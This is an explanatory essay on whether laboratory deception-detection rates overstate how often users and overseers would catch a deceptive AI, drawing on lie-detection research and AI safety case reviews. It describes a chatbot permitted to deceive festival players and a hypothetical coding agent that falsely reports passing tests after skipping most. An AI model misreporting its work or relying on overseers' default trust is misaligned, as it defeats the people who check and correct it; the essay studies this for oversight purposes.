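# Why laboratory deception-detection rates may overstate real-world catching of deceptive AI

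## How lie detection is measured in the laboratory

Lie-detection research studies how well people tell honest messages from deceptive ones. Psychologists have run experiments on this since at least 1941, and in the last two years researchers have begun running similar ones with an AI system as the liar. The experiments usually measure the percentage of judgements that were correct, and participants generally know beforehand that some of the messages may be untrue. People who ask a chatbot for advice, or who review an AI agent's work as part of their job, usually get no such warning. It is therefore unclear how well the laboratory rate predicts how often people would catch a deceptive AI system in ordinary use.

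In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) let visitors to an Italian-language science festival question two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, about a fictional crime such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. Players knew that exactly one of the two had permission to deceive them. They could ask each chatbot up to four questions and then had to choose which one to shut off. In 415 completed games, they picked the deceptive chatbot 235 times, or 56.6%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The deceptive chatbot hedged more and answered questions with questions more often. A simple statistical model trained on stylistic features like these identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of games.

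The festival figure would not support a safety plan that assumes staff reading an AI agent's reports will catch 57% of the deceptive ones. If each player either knew the answer or guessed, only about 13% knew, and half of the rest guessed correctly. The players were also looking for a deceiver they knew was there.

Real safety arguments sometimes rely on human vigilance with less evidence than this. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy) for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth to do severe harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers called that baseline "asserted, not demonstrated". They also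 found no account of who reviews the model's work, what authority those people have, or how fast they can intervene. A developer who wanted evidence for the baseline would naturally turn to detection experiments.

### Deception, error, users and overseers

Deceptive AI behaviour is an output or action by an AI system that leads a person to a false belief in service of an undisclosed aim. Park and colleagues similarly define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs for the sake of some outcome other than truth, a definition discussed in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026). Neither definition requires the system to have beliefs or intentions. That breadth suits classifying risks, according to the 2026 paper, but is too coarse to explain why a model produced a falsehood. A model may repeat a popular misconception because its training made the false sentence likely.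 That error has a different cause from a falsehood the model selects because it will mislead. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction, counting a hallucination (a confident fabrication) as deception only where it works as a strategic signal that shapes what the other party believes.

A person judging a message sees only the output, so the form of the deception matters more for detection than whether the aim came from training, a prompt or a human operator. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication (producing false content) from omission and from pragmatic distortion, such as hedging that understates how uncertain the system is. Lie-detection experiments mostly test fabrication. A judge looking for false statements will find none in a report whose only deception is leaving out a failed test.

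The people who might notice an AI system's deception are its users and overseers. A user turns to the system for a purpose of their own, such as getting a diagnosis, a holiday booking or working software. An overseer's job is to check the system's work or conduct, for example as a reviewer, auditor or evaluator. One person can be both, as when a programmer asks an agent for code and then reviews it for the company.

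The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. They should be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", a list that does not include deception. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

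### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from a study design that has changed little in decades. Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026) ran a typical recent version in *I Told You So!*.

The researchers filmed 14 people, known in the literature as senders, answering the same three questions about a bad experience: what happened, how it felt, and what they did. Each sender answered twice, once about a real event and once about an invented one that the researchers had told them to present as real. All the senders were acquaintances of the research assistants, so the team could verify the true stories. The senders knew that strangers would later judge their truthfulness. The recordings averaged about a minute and a half.

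The judges were 246 people who took an online survey. Before judging any statements, they read descriptions of 17 features of speech and indicated whether liars use each one more or less than honest people do, which made the purpose of the study obvious. Each judge then watched, heard or read four truthful and four deceptive statements, each from a different sender. After every statement, the judge rated its credibility from 1 to 10 and answered the question: "If you have to choose, do you find the statement truthful or deceptive?" Judges had to pick one of the two, so they couldn't report that they hadn't considered whether the sender was lying.

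The judges were significantly more accurate on truths than on lies, which researchers call the veracity effect. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between video, sound alone and transcripts.

### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

Each judge's eight answers can be scored in several ways, and the choice matters a good deal for what follows. The terms for these scores come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, such as hearing a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection among the theory's later uses.

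The hit rate is the share of deceptive messages that a judge calls deceptive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest messages that the judge calls deceptive. Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct.

Signal detection theory assumes that each message gives the judge an impression of how suspicious it is, and that the judge answers "deceptive" when this impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Lies seem more suspicious than truths on average, but the two ranges overlap. The judge's sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A d' of zero means that the judge cannot tell lies from truths.

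Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give formulas for d' and accuracy, using the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F). The formula for d' is d' = z(H) − z(F), where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. When lies and truths are equally common, accuracy = 0.5 + (H − F)/2.

The table applies them to two invented judges, each of whom hears 100 lies and 100 truths. The last row gives the criterion as the usual index c, which is zero for a judge who favors neither answer and positive for one who is reluctant to call anything deceptive.

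| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies called deceptive (of 100) | 30 | 68 |
| Truths called deceptive (of 100) | 16 | 50 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 68% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 57% | 59% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.76 | −0.23 |

The two judges are equally good at telling lies from truths, but Judge B needs less evidence to call something a lie. Judge B therefore catches more than twice as many lies but also accuses half of the honest senders. Their accuracy scores barely differ. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the proportion of correct answers mixes sensitivity with the judge's bias toward one answer, as does the hit rate alone. Even d' separates sensitivity from bias only if the impressions left by lies and by truths both follow a normal curve with the same spread, and they consider equal spread doubtful in many cases.

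For a deployed AI system, the quantity of interest is the catch rate, the share of deceptive acts in real use that someone notices and recognises as deceptive. The closest laboratory measure is the hit rate, but researchers usually emphasise accuracy.

### What Bond and DePaulo found

The most influential of those headline figures, 54%, comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many separate studies. Researchers still use the figure as the benchmark. Bogaard and colleagues cite it, and *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) refers readers to the same source for how well people detect deception.

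Bond and DePaulo gathered 206 documents dated from 1941 to 2005, 73 of them unpublished, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 messages from 4,435 senders. They included studies in which people aged 17 or older judged strangers in real time. They excluded studies in which judges were trained, told what to attend to, or given aids such as polygraph records, and those in which judges saw only lies or only truths. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, each about 52 seconds long and from a different sender. Of the 384 separate groups of judges, 343 judged equal numbers of lies and truths.

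In the 292 groups that gave lie-or-truth verdicts, average accuracy was 53.98%, or 53.46% when larger studies counted for more. Group accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, and fewer than one in seven groups passed 60%. For 207 groups, Bond and DePaulo could calculate accuracy separately for truths and lies. Judges correctly classified 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies (the paper's abstract gives 61% and 47%). The second figure is the hit rate, and the first implies a false-alarm rate of about 39%. With these rates, the formula above gives an accuracy of 54.4%.

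Average sensitivity was a d' of 0.24, about half that of the invented judges. The festival players' 56.6% also corresponds to a d' of about 0.24, after the standard correction for the fact that picking one of two candidates is easier than judging one alone. The match may be a coincidence, since the game used one model and three scenarios, but it gives no sign that people read a chatbot much better or worse than they read each other.

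Bond and DePaulo argue that people do have some ability to detect lies. Judges' responses to lies and to truths differ by about 0.40 standard deviations, measured against the variation among judges, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This shows that the ability is real, but it is weak evidence that the ability is useful. Bond and DePaulo write that decades of attempts had never raised detection rates to a level of much practical value.

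Bond and DePaulo also found that accuracy varied little between studies (a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points), while the share of lies that judges caught varied twice as much (12.5 points). In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to get more truths wrong; the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53. Bond and DePaulo attribute most of this to differences in how ready judges were to suspect a lie, not in how well they could tell lies from truths. The share of lies caught is therefore less stable than the 54% accuracy figure, because it depends on judges' readiness to suspect, which one would expect a warning to change.

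They also looked at what makes lies easier or harder to spot, comparing conditions within single experiments where they could and across the whole literature otherwise.

Judges who had only silent video were less accurate than judges who had sound or a transcript. Across studies, accuracy was 50.5% for video alone, 53.0% for audio alone and 54.0% for the two together. In direct comparisons, accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, audio and audiovisual recordings. This is mildly reassuring for the comparison with AI, since most AI output reaches people as text and judges lose little by reading a statement instead of watching and hearing it.

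Results were mixed on whether lies are easier to detect when the sender is motivated to be believed. Within experiments, lies from motivated senders were slightly easier to tell from truths (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations). Across studies, the advantage disappeared, with judges scoring 53.4% for unmotivated senders and 53.9% for motivated ones. Motivated senders looked less honest whether or not they were lying, and judges believed 53% of their messages, compared with 57% of messages from other senders. Bond and DePaulo suspect that fear of being disbelieved makes people resemble the stereotype of a nervous liar. A chatbot has no such nervousness to show, but the hedging in the festival game suggests that its wording can reveal deception.

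Preparation helped liars a little. Within experiments, judges assessed unplanned messages more accurately than planned ones, by 0.14 standard deviations, though comparisons across studies were again inconsistent.

In 19 studies where professionals such as police officers, psychiatrists and auditors judged the same messages as ordinary people, the professionals were no more accurate. Judges believed 65% of messages when the sender was talking to them, compared with about 56% when the sender was talking to someone else. Chatbot users judge messages addressed to them, while overseers who read logs afterwards judge messages addressed to someone else.

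### What the experimenter settles in advance

Judges in these experiments know from the start that deception may occur, a possibility people may never consider outside the laboratory. Clare (2014) reported in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* that people in typical deception experiments seldom judge truthfulness unless a researcher prompts them. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, starts from the premise that people passively presume others are honest.

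The experimenter also sets the base rate, the share of messages that are deceptive, nearly always at half. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, describes the even split as "ubiquitous". Accuracy changes with the base rate because people are not equally good at judging truths and lies, and nobody knows the base rate for a deployed AI system.

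Experiments also require the judge to decide whether each message is deceptive. In deployment, people aren't asked this after each reply, and a person who never considers it has in effect judged the reply honest. The judge in an experiment also has no other task, whereas a user may be booking a holiday and an overseer may have a queue of other items to review, so checking for deception competes with their main task.

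All of these differences make the experimental judge's task easier than the user's, except perhaps the base rate, whose effect depends on the score used. The last difference, the lack of outside evidence, makes the judge's task harder. Judges in experiments cannot look anything up, ask a third person or wait to see how things turn out. According to Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection*, confessions and later evidence expose most of the lies that people detect in everyday life. Users and overseers can get such evidence in varying degrees. A programmer can run the code a chatbot writes, but a patient may have no way to check its medical advice.

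Some overseers work in conditions closer to the laboratory's than others. An evaluator who tests a model for deceptive behaviour knows to look for deception and must judge whether it is present. A code reviewer reading an agent's two-hundredth change of the week is expected to find faults in general but has no particular reason to think of deception.

One view is that laboratory rates overstate how often people would catch deception in deployment, because experiments prompt a suspicion that people don't have in ordinary use. Another is that they understate it, because experiments remove the evidence, time and context that usually expose lies. A third is that no single rate transfers to deployment, because each depends on the mix of messages and the circumstances in which it was measured.

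## The case that laboratory rates overstate: people believe by default

The view that laboratory rates are too high comes mostly from Levine's truth-default theory. Levine thinks that outside the laboratory, people usually miss a lie because they never ask themselves whether the message is honest. This failure comes before the errors in judgment, such as watching for the wrong signs, that researchers have often used to explain missed lies. If he is right, an experiment that asks every participant whether a message is honest skips the step where most detection fails.

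### How suspicion starts and when it becomes a verdict

In truth-default theory, people believe what they are told until something triggers suspicion. Clare lists five possible triggers from Levine's 2014 statement of the theory. The listener may see a motive for deceiving, the speaker may seem dishonest, the message may be incoherent, it may conflict with something the listener knows, or a third party may warn of deception.

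A person becomes suspicious only if a trigger, or a combination of triggers, is strong enough to cross a threshold. They then stop taking the message at face value and look for evidence. They conclude that the message is deceptive only if the evidence is strong enough to cross a second threshold. Otherwise, they stay suspicious or go back to believing the message.

Suppose a coding agent tells a programmer that every test passed. By default, the programmer accepts the report and moves on. But if the programmer notices that the tests finished in two seconds instead of the usual ten minutes, that may be enough to cross the first threshold. The programmer then opens the log and finds that the agent skipped most of the tests. Crossing the second threshold depends on how the programmer explains the skipped tests. Many would blame a bug, which means they would find a fault without recognising any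 deception.

The two thresholds also help to separate the truth-default from truth bias. Someone in the truth-default has not considered whether a message is honest, whereas people can show truth bias even while they are considering it. Levine, in *When to believe lies*, an essay for general readers, notes that participants in lie-detection studies still lean towards belief after a warning that some messages may be false. The experimenter's question has taken them past the first threshold, but a one-minute statement from a stranger seldom contains enough evidence to take them past the second. (Street's adaptive lie detector account treats the same leaning as an educated guess by people who lack good clues.)

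The theory began with this tendency to believe. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that in his first deception experiment, as a graduate student, he and his colleague made participants suspicious and found that they were still truth-biased. At first he blamed flawed or lazy thinking. He now considers the default useful because communication could not function if people had to assess the truth of everything they heard, and because most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is usually correct.

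Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that trust is useful when most communication is honest and being fooled does little harm, but that suspicion helps when deception is common or especially damaging. Believing by default may therefore serve the overseer of an AI agent that can move money less well than it serves someone asking a chatbot for a recipe.

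### What the question "truth or lie?" supplies

The theory implies that catching a lie at the time of hearing it takes two steps, which can be written as a product:

share of lies caught at the time = share of lies that arouse suspicion × share of those that the person then judges deceptive

A study that asks for a verdict on every message in effect sets the chance of suspicion at 100% and measures how often suspicious people recognize a lie. Bond and DePaulo's average hit rate of about 48% is such a measurement. If only one lie in ten aroused suspicion, and people caught those at the laboratory rate, they would catch about 5% of all lies.

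The second term would probably be higher in real use than in the laboratory, because an experimenter's question gives no information about which messages are false, whereas a two-second test run is itself evidence. But even if the second term were 100%, the total could not exceed the first term, which is 10% in this example.

Levine writes that people's unprompted accuracy at detecting lies in real time "approaches zero". His favourite example comes from psychology experiments that use confederates, research assistants who pose as fellow participants. He says researchers who use them know that the real participants almost never suspect an impostor, so accuracy is "near zero, not 54%". The example fits the theory well, but it rests on researchers' impressions, not a count. Researchers also design these roles to be believable, and a participant who had doubts might not mention them.

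### How often people raise deception unprompted

Unprompted suspicion is hard to measure because asking people whether they are suspicious would prompt them. Clare and Levine avoided this by asking people to list the thoughts they'd had, then coding the lists for mentions of honesty or deception. Clare reports two experiments that used this method.

In the first experiment, 72 people watched videotaped interviews in which speakers talked about their own lives. Participants listed their thoughts either before or after answering the usual question about whether the speaker was lying. Those who listed their thoughts first mentioned honesty or deception for 4.23% of messages, compared with 23.93% for those who had already answered the question. In the second experiment, 68 people interviewed a confederate face to face and gave their answers aloud. The corresponding figures were under 1%, which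 was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 8.46%. Clare and Levine later published *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) on the same subject.

These low numbers need adjusting before they can be read as rates of suspicion. The participants in the 23.93% group had all just been asked about honesty, so they had presumably all considered it, yet they listed it for only about a quarter of messages. Thought-listing evidently misses most of the times people consider honesty. If the unprompted group left out its thoughts about honesty at the same rate, it considered honesty for about 18% of messages (4.23 divided by 23.93), and the face-to-face group did so for under 12%. This correction is rough, and lies may arouse suspicion more often than truths do. With 18% as the first term and the laboratory's 48% as the second, people would catch about 8% of lies at the time.

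Clare's third experiment tested whether people think about honesty more when a message matters to them. He showed 186 undergraduates a ten-minute job interview. Some believed the applicant wanted a research assistant post, and others believed she wanted a seat on a student advisory board that could affect their lives. Clare also warned some of them that the applicant might be somewhat deceptive and asked them to try to detect whether she was lying.

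Personal stakes made almost no difference. Participants listed an average of 0.81 thoughts about honesty when the post could affect them and 0.72 when it could not, out of roughly seven relevant thoughts. This was a weak test, because participants in the high-stakes group rated the interview's importance to them barely above the middle of the scale. Telling participants to look for lies had a clearer effect, raising the average from 0.57 to 1.17.

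About 41% of the participants listed no thoughts about honesty, even though a job applicant has an obvious motive to mislead. Slightly more participants commented on the applicant's neckline (59.7%) than on her honesty (59.1%).

Clare thought the modest effect of the instruction should alarm researchers who depend on such instructions. Requiring people to give a verdict probably does more than the instruction to stop them from believing by default.

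Other studies have found that people rarely mention deception even when the material gives them better reason to doubt it. In 2020, Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore showed each participant one of six video clips, including lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an over-the-top satire of such a report. They then searched the participants' listed thoughts for words related to deception. Only the satire produced much disbelief, and some of its viewers expressed none. A word search will miss doubts phrased in other ways, but the difference between clips suggests that the method can detect disbelief when it is common.

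### Silence and unspoken doubt

The most serious problem with the thought-listing evidence is that someone who doesn't mention deception may still have doubts, as some of the same studies show.

Clementson and Xie (2022), in *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection?*, showed 294 American voters a news interview with a presidential candidate, varying the candidate's party and whether the candidate was honest or deceptive. Most voters did not mention deception when they listed their thoughts, even when a candidate from the other party was deceiving them. But on rating scales, the same voters reported distrust and suspicion and said they had perceived deceptive messages.

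Clare found a similar gap. Participants who were not told to look for lies averaged 5.26 out of 7 on a scale of how much they had considered the applicant's honesty. Their thought lists showed little sign that they had considered it, and the two measures correlated at only 0.33. Clare suspected that one or both measures might be poor, and that the scale might partly reflect how dishonest the applicant seemed.

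Levine's theory can explain both results, since a rating scale about honesty itself triggers suspicion. On this account, the voters became suspicious when they read the questions and then described that suspicion as a reaction to the interview. Alternatively, they had doubts all along and did not mention them. Neither study can separate these explanations, because each measured private doubt by asking about it.

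ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, offer a reason why people might keep doubts to themselves, or even out of their own awareness. Calling someone a liar can damage the relationship, and a mistaken accusation can harm the accuser's reputation. They propose that people register lies without being conscious of it, and that this information reaches awareness only when the cost of being deceived exceeds the cost of showing distrust. They call this the tipping point framework.

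Some of their evidence concerns how people respond to someone who has lied to them. In one set of studies, people felt less comfortable and more suspicious after talking to a friend whom the researchers had told to lie, although they did no better than chance when asked whether the friend had lied. In economic games, people were less interested in dealing again with partners who had lied to them, even though they didn't know about the lies.

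The claim that people unconsciously detect lies well has weaker support than the narrower claim that doubts go unspoken. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reviews the dispute. It cites a meta-analysis in which most indirect measures of detection did no better than direct questions, and a large replication that failed to reproduce a prominent finding that people judge lies better when distracted from deliberating.

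Clare's result on stakes also does not fit the framework easily, because under that theory a message that matters more to the listener should prompt more doubts. But his manipulation of stakes was weak, so the effect could still exist.

Unspoken doubts give people some protection only if they act on them. A user who is uneasy about a chatbot's answer might check it elsewhere, but an overseer who feels uneasy and approves the work anyway has no protection. Studies of whether people raise deception unprompted therefore give good evidence that they seldom do, but weaker evidence that they seldom have doubts. To distinguish silence from a lack of doubt, researchers would have to observe what people do, such as whether they check a claim before relying on it.

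If the social explanation is right and people stay quiet out of politeness, users should accuse a chatbot of lying more readily than they would a person, because no friendship is at risk. An overseer may have other reasons to stay quiet, such as not wanting to delay a project or embarrass the team that built the system.

### What happens when researchers induce suspicion

If believing by default is the main obstacle to catching lies, making people suspicious should help. It does seem to help, but mostly by making them more likely to judge anyone a liar, including honest speakers.

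In 1990, McCornack and Levine tested 107 dating couples, on the theory that romantic partners would trust each other too much to notice lies. Arousing suspicion with a warning substantially improved people's accuracy at detecting their partner's lies under certain conditions. How suspicious a person generally was also mattered. According to Levine, the warning reduced truth bias but didn't eliminate it.

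The 1990 results led to the idea that moderate suspicion might be best for accuracy. Levine and Rachel Kim tested this in 2011 against a simpler idea, that suspicion has opposite effects on truths and lies. They had 91 participants, under three levels of induced suspicion, judge videotaped interviews in which people denied cheating. The results fit the simpler idea better. As suspicion rose, participants judged lies more accurately and truths less accurately, and Levine reports that the gains and losses averaged out.

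We would expect this if suspicion lowers the criterion but leaves sensitivity roughly unchanged, as with the two invented judges in the earlier table. A researcher who compares only overall accuracy with and without a warning may therefore conclude that the warning did nothing. Stel and colleagues suggest this as one reason some experiments found no effect of suspicion.

Findings in the wider literature are more mixed than the 2011 result. Stel and colleagues list three studies in which suspicion had little or no effect on accuracy, one in which suspicious experts did worse but suspicious novices did not, and one in which accuracy on truths was highest under moderate suspicion. They still conclude that, on balance, suspicion often raises accuracy on lies and lowers it on truths.

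All these experiments probably understate the difference between a person on guard and one who isn't. Even the least suspicious participants had to say whether they thought each speaker was lying, so they were no longer believing by default. The studies therefore compare mildly alert people with very alert people. They can't measure the difference between never thinking of deception and thinking of it at all, which is larger if Clare's figures are roughly right.

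### The dispute over distrust

Stel and colleagues challenged the idea that putting people on guard helps them detect lies. They argued that distrust makes people deliberate, and that deliberation leads them to rely on false beliefs about how liars behave, such as that liars avoid eye contact.

The researchers wanted to make people distrustful without mentioning distrust, so they asked some participants to squint while watching videos and others to open their eyes wide. In a pilot with 24 people, squinting had lowered ratings of the trustworthiness of photographed faces from 4.64 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale.

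In the main experiment, 93 students watched eight videos of people denying they had stolen $100. Half of these people were lying. Students who opened their eyes wide rated the liars as more deceitful than the truth-tellers (4.22 against 3.27 out of 7). Students who squinted did worse than guessing, rating the truth-tellers as more deceitful than the liars (4.15 against 3.27).

A second experiment, with 54 students, added a group with no instructions about their eyes. Each student watched one of four silent clips and explained their rating. Squinters rated the truth-tellers at 5.31 and the liars at 3.19, while the other two groups did not reliably tell them apart. Squinters who watched a truth-teller also cited more false signs of lying, which statistically accounted for part of the effect.

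Levine agreed that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest messages, but he doubted the rest. People normally do slightly better than chance, whereas the squinters in the second experiment erred by about two standard deviations in the wrong direction. He argued that false beliefs could not produce an error that large. Eye contact and smiling are nearly useless as signs of deception, so someone who relies on them should do about as well as chance. A judge would need signs that reliably point the wrong way to do much worse.

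Levine thought the speakers in the videos were a more likely cause. Some people seem honest whether or not they are, others are truthful but awkward, and observers tend to agree about who seems honest. He calls speakers "mismatched" when the impression they give is the opposite of the truth. In a study with few speakers, a couple of mismatched ones can reverse the result, so his theory predicts that such studies will contradict each other.

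Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, replied that Levine had compared their findings with the wrong research. They distinguished suspicion, which is being unsure of someone's motives, from distrust, which is expecting those motives to be bad, and said the earlier studies had induced suspicion or nothing at all. They also pointed out that one of the false signs does reverse the truth. Many people think that liars move their hands more, but liars move them less, and 27.8% of the participants mentioned hand movements. Finally, they said they had claimed only that false beliefs explained part of the effect.

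Levine cited a 2005 training experiment, run with colleagues, as evidence that teaching people the wrong signs of deception does not push their accuracy below chance. Stel and van Dijk cited the same experiment as an example of below-chance accuracy.

The distinction between suspicion and distrust is fair, but Levine's explanation seems more likely to account for the size of the effect. The experiments used only eight and four clips, and the second averaged nine people per combination of condition and speaker type. Squinting lowered ratings of liars' deceitfulness in the first experiment but made no significant difference to them in the second. Suspicion of honest speakers increased in both.

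The dispute has less bearing on the truth-default than it may seem to, because Stel and van Dijk report that all their participants knew beforehand that they would be rating truthfulness. The squinters and the others had already crossed the first threshold, so the experiments test how well people judge truthfulness once they are asked to. They don't measure how often people would do so unprompted. The experiments do add to the evidence that general wariness can make people doubt honest output without catching more deception, which is relevant to anyone writing a warning about AI.

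### From human speakers to AI systems

Nearly all of the evidence above concerns people listening to other people. Levine (2026) extends the theory to AI in *Automated Trust*, and one of his opening examples is students who used references that an AI system had made up. The students seem to have defaulted to believing the AI, but made-up references are usually errors rather than deception, and one example cannot establish how common the default is.

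Users may believe a chatbot less readily than they believe a person, or more readily. Levine's case for the default depends on most people being honest, and users may not assume the same of a chatbot. Many have heard that chatbots make things up, which amounts to a third-party warning, though about error rather than deception. On the other hand, a person who thinks of a chatbot as a tool may never imagine that it could have an aim of its own or one that its operator gave it, which would remove the first trigger on Levine's list, a perceived motive to deceive. The second trigger, a manner that seems dishonest, may also be missing, since a chatbot doesn't stammer or look away when its answer is false.

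The argument has least force for evaluators who test models for deception, because the laboratory leaves out no step that their job includes.

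## The case that laboratory rates understate: experiments remove what exposes lies

Laboratory rates may instead understate how often people catch lies in the real world, because judges in experiments have little at stake and can't ask questions, check facts or wait to see what happens. On this view, the 54% figure measures how well people detect lies without most of the methods they normally use.

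Bond and DePaulo share this concern about their own 54% figure. They note that experimenters limit the time judges have, hide what the speaker stands to gain, and make every speaker lie, including people who would normally refuse. Jurors, by contrast, discount an expert witness's testimony after learning that the expert received a fee. Bond and DePaulo say such information might someday raise accuracy above 90%.

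### How people discover lies in everyday life

Much of the argument rests on a 2002 study by Park, Levine and colleagues, *How People Really Detect Lies*. They asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and to describe how they found out and how long it took. Only 2.4% had relied solely on how the liar spoke or behaved. The figure rises to 11.3% if it includes students who combined such signs with something else. Students mostly learned the truth from other people, physical evidence, a confession or a conflict with something they already knew. Nuria Sanchez, who reviews this research, adds that most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and that most of the lies came to light hours, weeks or months later.

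Most later studies found the same pattern. Masip and Sánchez (2019), in *How People Really Suspect Lies*, pooled the available data from students, other members of the public and police officers in two countries. About 82% of the clues people mentioned came from outside the liar's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour itself. Sánchez notes that one later study, which she ran with Masip, did not find this pattern.

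Of these groups, the police officers are the most like overseers. When they recalled lies they had discovered at work, they cited outside information for 95% of the lies and the liar's behaviour for 38%, including some lies for which they cited both.

These surveys have a serious selection problem, because nobody can recall a lie they never discovered. Suppose people hear 100 lies and discover ten, eight of them through outside evidence. A survey would find that evidence exposed 80% of discovered lies. It would find the same percentage if people had discovered 90 lies, 72 of them through evidence. The surveys therefore show how people discover lies, but not how many they discover.

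The wording of the question also matters. Park and colleagues asked students when they "knew for sure" that the person had lied, which favours hard evidence over impressions. In 2018, Novotny and colleagues asked some students about a lie they had discovered and others about one they had only suspected. One of the 75 students who described a discovered lie had relied on behaviour alone, compared with 43% of the 83 who described a suspected lie.

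Novotny and colleagues concluded that behaviour is the main source of suspicion. Masip and Sánchez reanalysed the data and found that it was not, since students mentioned outside information at least as often as behaviour, even for suspected lies. But they agreed that behaviour plays a larger part in suspicion than in discovery. A speaker's manner may therefore prompt others to start checking, even if it seldom proves that the speaker lied.

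### Whether higher stakes give liars away

Critics have long complained that laboratory lies are too trivial. Someone who might go to prison should find it harder to hide fear or guilt than a student lying for course credit, so judges should catch serious lies more often.

In *Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (2009), O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues tested this by comparing 23 studies of 31 police groups in eight countries. They counted a lie as high-stakes if it involved the liar personally, carried substantial rewards or punishments, or both. Officers who judged high-stakes lies were significantly more accurate than those who judged low-stakes ones.

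*High stakes lies* also suggests that laboratory rates understate how well people detect lies. In the study, 70 police officers and 37 other people watched 36 videos of people lying or telling the truth in extremely serious real-life situations. The police were right 72% of the time and the others 68%. The majority judgment was right for 33 of the 36 videos (92%), so most of these speakers were fairly easy to read.

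In *The truth about lies*, Porter and ten Brinke (2010) describe a less encouraging result, in which police officers who judged real people making public pleas did no better than chance. They also note that few studies have used real high-stakes lies.

The 2009 comparison cannot isolate the effect of stakes, because the studies it pooled differed in other ways. One was an experiment on interviewing with evidence (described below), in which training made a large difference. "High-stakes" is also a broad category. Humintell's *Police Lie Detection Accuracy* (2010), a summary by a company that sells training in reading people, quotes a definition that includes lies about "a strongly held opinion".

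The main reply is the Bond and DePaulo finding described in the first section. Across the wider literature, judges were no better at telling whether motivated senders were lying, perhaps because honest people with a lot at stake look nervous too. In silent video, judges believed unmotivated senders 54% of the time and motivated ones 47%, but motivation had no effect on how truthful they sounded. Bond and DePaulo also warn that accuracy rates of around 70% tend to come from tests with few messages, where chance is the most likely explanation. The 36 videos are more than twice the usual number, but they still come from one set of speakers.

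Evidence on experienced judges does not support the argument either. Across the literature, professionals seemed about one percentage point more accurate than other judges, but the difference disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for how the studies differed. Professionals did believe fewer messages than other judges did (52% against 56%).

The argument that high stakes expose liars is the weakest in this section when applied to AI, because it depends on the liar showing fear or guilt. The judge's stakes could still matter. Only about 12% of the groups Bond and DePaulo reviewed had any special incentive to detect lies, while a user about to act on a chatbot's financial advice has a strong one.

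### What knowing the context adds

There is stronger evidence that judges do better when they know something about the subject. Blair, Levine and Shaw published ten studies in *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010). Some judges received background information about the situation, while others had only the recording. According to Sanchez, accuracy across eight experiments averaged 75% with this information and 57% without it.

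In nine of the ten studies, the researchers varied only the background information given to judges, so the speakers' manner was equally revealing in both conditions. (The source is Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), a summary by a firm that trains interrogators.) The improvement therefore came from judges using the background information to assess what the speakers said.

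Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) uses a police interview as an example. A viewer who knows the basic facts of the crime, and whether the man being interviewed is a suspect, witness or victim, can check his answers against those facts. The article also cites a 2001 study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus.

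Context helps judges tell lies from truths, whereas the warnings discussed in the previous section mostly made them readier to call anyone a liar. Bond and DePaulo calculate that when lies and truths are equally common, judges of average sensitivity could reach at most 54.8% accuracy, however readily they called people liars, so extra suspicion alone could not get them to 75%. For a judge who favours neither answer, the rise from 57% to 75% corresponds to an increase in sensitivity (d') from about 0.35 to 1.35.

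Knowing the speaker helps much less than knowing the subject. Bond and DePaulo found that judges were 55.9% accurate when they had seen a sender before and 52.3% accurate when they had not. Judges also tended to give familiar senders the benefit of the doubt. If the same holds for AI, knowing the topic may help a person detect a chatbot's deception more than months of using the chatbot would.

Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, separates the content of a message from its cues, which are features an observer can count or time. The number of details in a story is a cue, and liars and honest people can both supply plenty. Whether those details fit what else is known concerns content. Levine recommends ignoring cues and general manner, and judging content against as much background as possible.

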